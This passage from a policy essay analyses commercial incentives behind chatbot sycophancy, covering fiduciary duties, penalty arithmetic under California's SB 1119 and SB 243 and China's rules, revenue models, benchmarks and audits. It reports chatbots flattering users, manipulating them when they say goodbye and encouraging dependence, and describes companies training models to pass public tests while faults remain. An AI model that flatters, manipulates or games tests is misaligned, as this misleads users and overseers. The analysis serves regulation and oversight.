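- Measures of engagement tied to retention or revenue create a conflict of interest, because they give the developer its own stake in how the assistant responds.

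Under this scheme, the thumbs-up ratings in OpenAI's April 2025 update are in the second category, and the daily return rate used to help select the update is in the third.

Fiduciary law requires trustees and others who must put someone else's interests first to eliminate a conflict of interest if they can, and otherwise to neutralise it so that it does not affect their judgement. If they can do neither, they must stop the activity. Lange proposes to neutralise developers' conflicts by separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that control training and evaluation. Independent reviewers would check whether training serves users' interests, and the company would record its reasons for each decision.

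The conflict of interest breaches the duty even if nobody is harmed, just as a trustee may not invest a client's money in the trustee's own business even if the investment succeeds. This could make the duty easier to enforce than a rule that requires proof of injury. Fixing a model that flatters users would not be enough, because the same people would make the next decision under the same conflict.

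Separating teams may not be enough either, since OpenAI gave more weight to user data than to the misgivings of its Model Behavior team before the April 2025 update. A safety team therefore needs the power to block a release, as well as independence from the people who track engagement.

Lange also accepts that training on human feedback can produce sycophancy whatever the developer's revenue model. Removing the conflict would leave that cause in place, although the separate duty of care could require developers to look for the resulting harm. The proposal does not settle who, if anyone, owes these duties when people run openly available models on their own computers. Its duties are to users, so they do little to protect outsiders, such as a company whose systems an agent attacks.

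### A penalty compared with a rise in retention

Whether a rule changes incentives depends on how the expected penalty compares with the gain from breaking it. Suppose a companion app signs up 1 million subscribers a year at $10 a month. If 90% renew each month, the average subscriber stays 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 months and pays $100.

A clingier chatbot raises the monthly renewal rate by 1%, from 90% to 90.9%. This prevents 9% of monthly departures, so the average subscriber stays for 1/(1 − 0.909), or 10.99, months instead of 10 and pays $109.90 instead of $100. Revenue rises by almost 10%. If the extra months cost nothing to provide, the company gains $9.9 million from each year's new subscribers.

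Suppose 20,000 of these subscribers are children in California and the clinging behaviour breaks the rules. SB 1119 allows penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. SB 243 lets each injured user claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. China's highest fine is RMB 200,000, or about $30,000. The last column shows how likely the penalty must be for its expected cost to equal the gain.

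| Rule and assumed case | Maximum or assumed penalty | Chance needed to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| China, highest fine for one violation | $30,000 | Impossible |
| SB 243, 100 users each win $1,000 | $100,000 | Impossible |
| SB 1119, negligent violation | $100 million | 9.9% |
| SB 1119, intentional violation | $300 million | 3.3% |

China's fine is trivial for such a company, even if the authorities impose it every time. But the authorities can also order the company to stop offering the service. If that meant losing all the revenue from a year's subscribers, a 9% chance of closure would cancel the gain. China's rules could be a strong deterrent if companies believe the authorities will use this power.

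SB 1119 can also make the behaviour unprofitable, but only when the users are children. The app could stop it for its 20,000 young Californian users, give up about $200,000, and keep the other $9.7 million. It would then fully comply with the law without changing how it treats adults, so even a high penalty would not protect them.

Liability for past conduct can be much larger. CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media* reported that Meta had agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle a 2023 lawsuit in which California and 28 other states alleged that it had designed features to addict children. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026) doesn't name the company but appears to describe the same settlement, with figures of up to $17.1 billion and 47 states.

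That case concerned social media and settled about three years after the lawsuit was filed. A company that discounts future money at 20% a year would treat a $100 million penalty three years away like a $58 million penalty today. A company that needs strong user growth to raise its next funding round may discount the penalty even more.

### Advertising, subscriptions and business customers

How much a company gains from a given behaviour depends on its revenue model. OpenAI has introduced advertising in ChatGPT, while Anthropic has pledged to keep Claude ad-free. Suppose a message costs one cent to answer and brings in two cents from advertising. Ten extra messages would earn an ad-funded company 10 cents after costs, while a company that charges a flat subscription would lose 10 cents.

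The subscription company could still gain if those messages make the user more attached to the product and so more likely to renew. Raising the chance of renewal by half a percentage point is worth 10 cents, which covers the cost of the messages. A subscription therefore removes the direct reward for longer conversations but still rewards attachment.

Selling to businesses changes the incentive again, because the buyer may not be the user. An employer has little reason to pay for flattery, but it wants tasks finished and may not notice an unsafe shortcut. If it pays by usage, the developer also earns more when the system does unnecessary work. Public and non-profit developers have no sales to protect, but they may still need good test scores to impress their funders.

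There is little evidence that revenue models predict how AI systems behave. The approval rates that Cheng and colleagues measured did not closely match how companies earn money, and neither did the DarkBench scores. A non-profit's models also learned to agree with users. The companion app that never manipulated users when they said goodbye differed from the others in purpose as well as revenue model, so its revenue model may not explain the difference.

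Comparing companies is unlikely to show whether revenue models affect how AI systems behave, because there are so few companies. Suppose researchers tested three companies funded by advertising and three that sell to businesses, and the business suppliers had the three least flattering systems. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so this result would occur by chance one time in 20 even if revenue made no difference. Any other trait that divided the companies in the same way, such as which contractor they used, would explain the result equally well.

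A better test would follow one company through a change in its revenue model. Researchers could ask a chatbot the same questions before and after it began to carry advertising, and account for other updates. They could also compare its answers to users who see adverts with those to paying subscribers. If both groups used the same underlying model but got different answers, the business model would be a more plausible cause than the training data.

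A company's pledge to avoid advertising is also easier to reverse than a law. The pledge may last if customers value it, but competitors' advertising revenue could make it more expensive to keep. SB 1119 limits one advertising incentive for every company by banning them from using personal information from children's chats to target adverts at those children. It allows adverts based on interests in goods or services that a child expresses during a session, so companies can still make money from longer conversations with children.

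### Making faults visible

A company has more reason to remove a fault if customers can see which products have it. In the retention example, the $9.9 million gain would disappear, even without a regulatory penalty, if a published test result deterred 9% of would-be subscribers. But publishing results works only if customers dislike the fault.

Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) suggests asking companies whether they have run A/B tests of flattering and less flattering behaviour, and how the versions affected retention and paid subscriptions. The answers would provide much more direct evidence about commercial incentives than outsiders can get by testing finished models. It also suggests asking whether executives' pay depends on user growth.

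Georgetown Law's *What Would It Take for AI Companies to Reduce AI Sycophancy Risks?* (2025) calls for companies to publish sycophancy tests before each release, name the people who authorised the release, and audit their training data for anything that rewards agreement. It also proposes separating revenue decisions from safety decisions and recalling chatbots that companies cannot make safe. According to the paper, few companies are likely to do these things voluntarily, because they may conflict with how the companies make money.

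Voluntary disclosure can be selective. Georgetown Law criticised an OpenAI report on mental health conversations because the company chose the categories itself, did not describe its method in detail and warned that later figures might not be comparable. Customers cannot reward improvement if the measure changes each time. They also need every company to use the same measure, because otherwise each can publish the test on which it does best.

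Public tests such as SycEval, DarkBench and GlazeBench offer a common measure, but companies can train their models to pass them. Suppose users can hint at the answer they want in 20 ways, and a public test covers five. A company could fix those five and get a perfect score with 15 faults left. An auditor who secretly chose five of the 20 at random would almost certainly find a remaining fault. If the company had fixed all but two, that chance would fall to 45%, so real improvement would bring better results.

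SB 1119 partly addresses this problem. An operator that relies only on public benchmarks in its risk assessment must explain why it did no other tests. Operators must also have an independent child-safety audit by 2029 and every two years after that. They must publish a high-level summary, but any full report they give the attorney general is confidential. Parents may therefore learn that a company passed but be unable to compare its chatbot with a competitor's.

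Audits can also differ in scope. California's audit covers a company's controls for protecting children and may not examine the reward signals used in training. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits from 2028. If auditors in both states used the same tests, their audits would share the same gaps, even if the auditors were independent of the companies.

Regulators can demand information that companies would not give to customers. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request documents about general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies with companion-like chatbots to provide information, including how they make money from engagement. Such inquiries can reveal an incentive that several companies share, but they help buyers only if the regulator publishes or acts on what it learns.

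In China, app stores must check that an app has completed any required safety assessment before listing it. The check protects people who would never read a test report, but it gives a company little reason to do better than the minimum needed for approval.

### Cost, evasion and lost warmth

Industry groups opposed an earlier version of SB 1119 as burdensome and too prescriptive, and one argued that it would impose disproportionate costs on startups. The concern about startups is reasonable because many compliance costs are fixed. A $500,000 audit would cost 0.1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, but 5% for one with $10 million. If small companies left the market, customers would have fewer alternatives to the large ones.

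The final law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from audits until 2032. This reduces the cost, but a small app can manipulate a child as effectively as a large one. Exempt companies must still follow the law's rules on flattery and time limits.

OpenAI publicly supported SB 1119, although the law will apply to it. A company that wants to protect children has good reason to support a rule that also binds its rivals, because it will lose fewer users when it adds protections. Large companies can also afford compliance more easily than new competitors can, so OpenAI's support doesn't prove that the law will greatly change the company's behavior.

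Users may evade the rules as well. CBN reports that many Australian teenagers still reach social media platforms despite age restrictions. SB 1119 also lets operators apply the protections for children to everyone. Children then gain nothing by lying about their age, but adults face the same limits until the operator knows they are not children. Companies could also try to avoid the rules by describing a companion as a work assistant, or by serving users from abroad. Latham & Watkins thinks China's rules are unlikely to apply to offshore providers.

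The rules can also remove things that users value. SB 1119 requires operators to take measures to keep chatbots from encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support. This could prevent harmful dependence, but a cautious company might make its chatbot distant even when a lonely child needs a kind reply. Turning off memory could also make a chatbot less helpful to someone who does not want to explain a difficult situation again. Xin describes balancing user protection with respect for autonomy as an open problem for China's rules too.

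Critics quoted by CBN also call California's new technology laws a "First Amendment nightmare". That objection probably applies more strongly to rules about what a chatbot may say than to rules about what a company may reward in training. A training rule would also leave companies freer to build warm chatbots, as long as they did not train them to keep people talking. But outsiders would need a company's records to check what it rewarded, whereas they can check what a chatbot says by talking to it.
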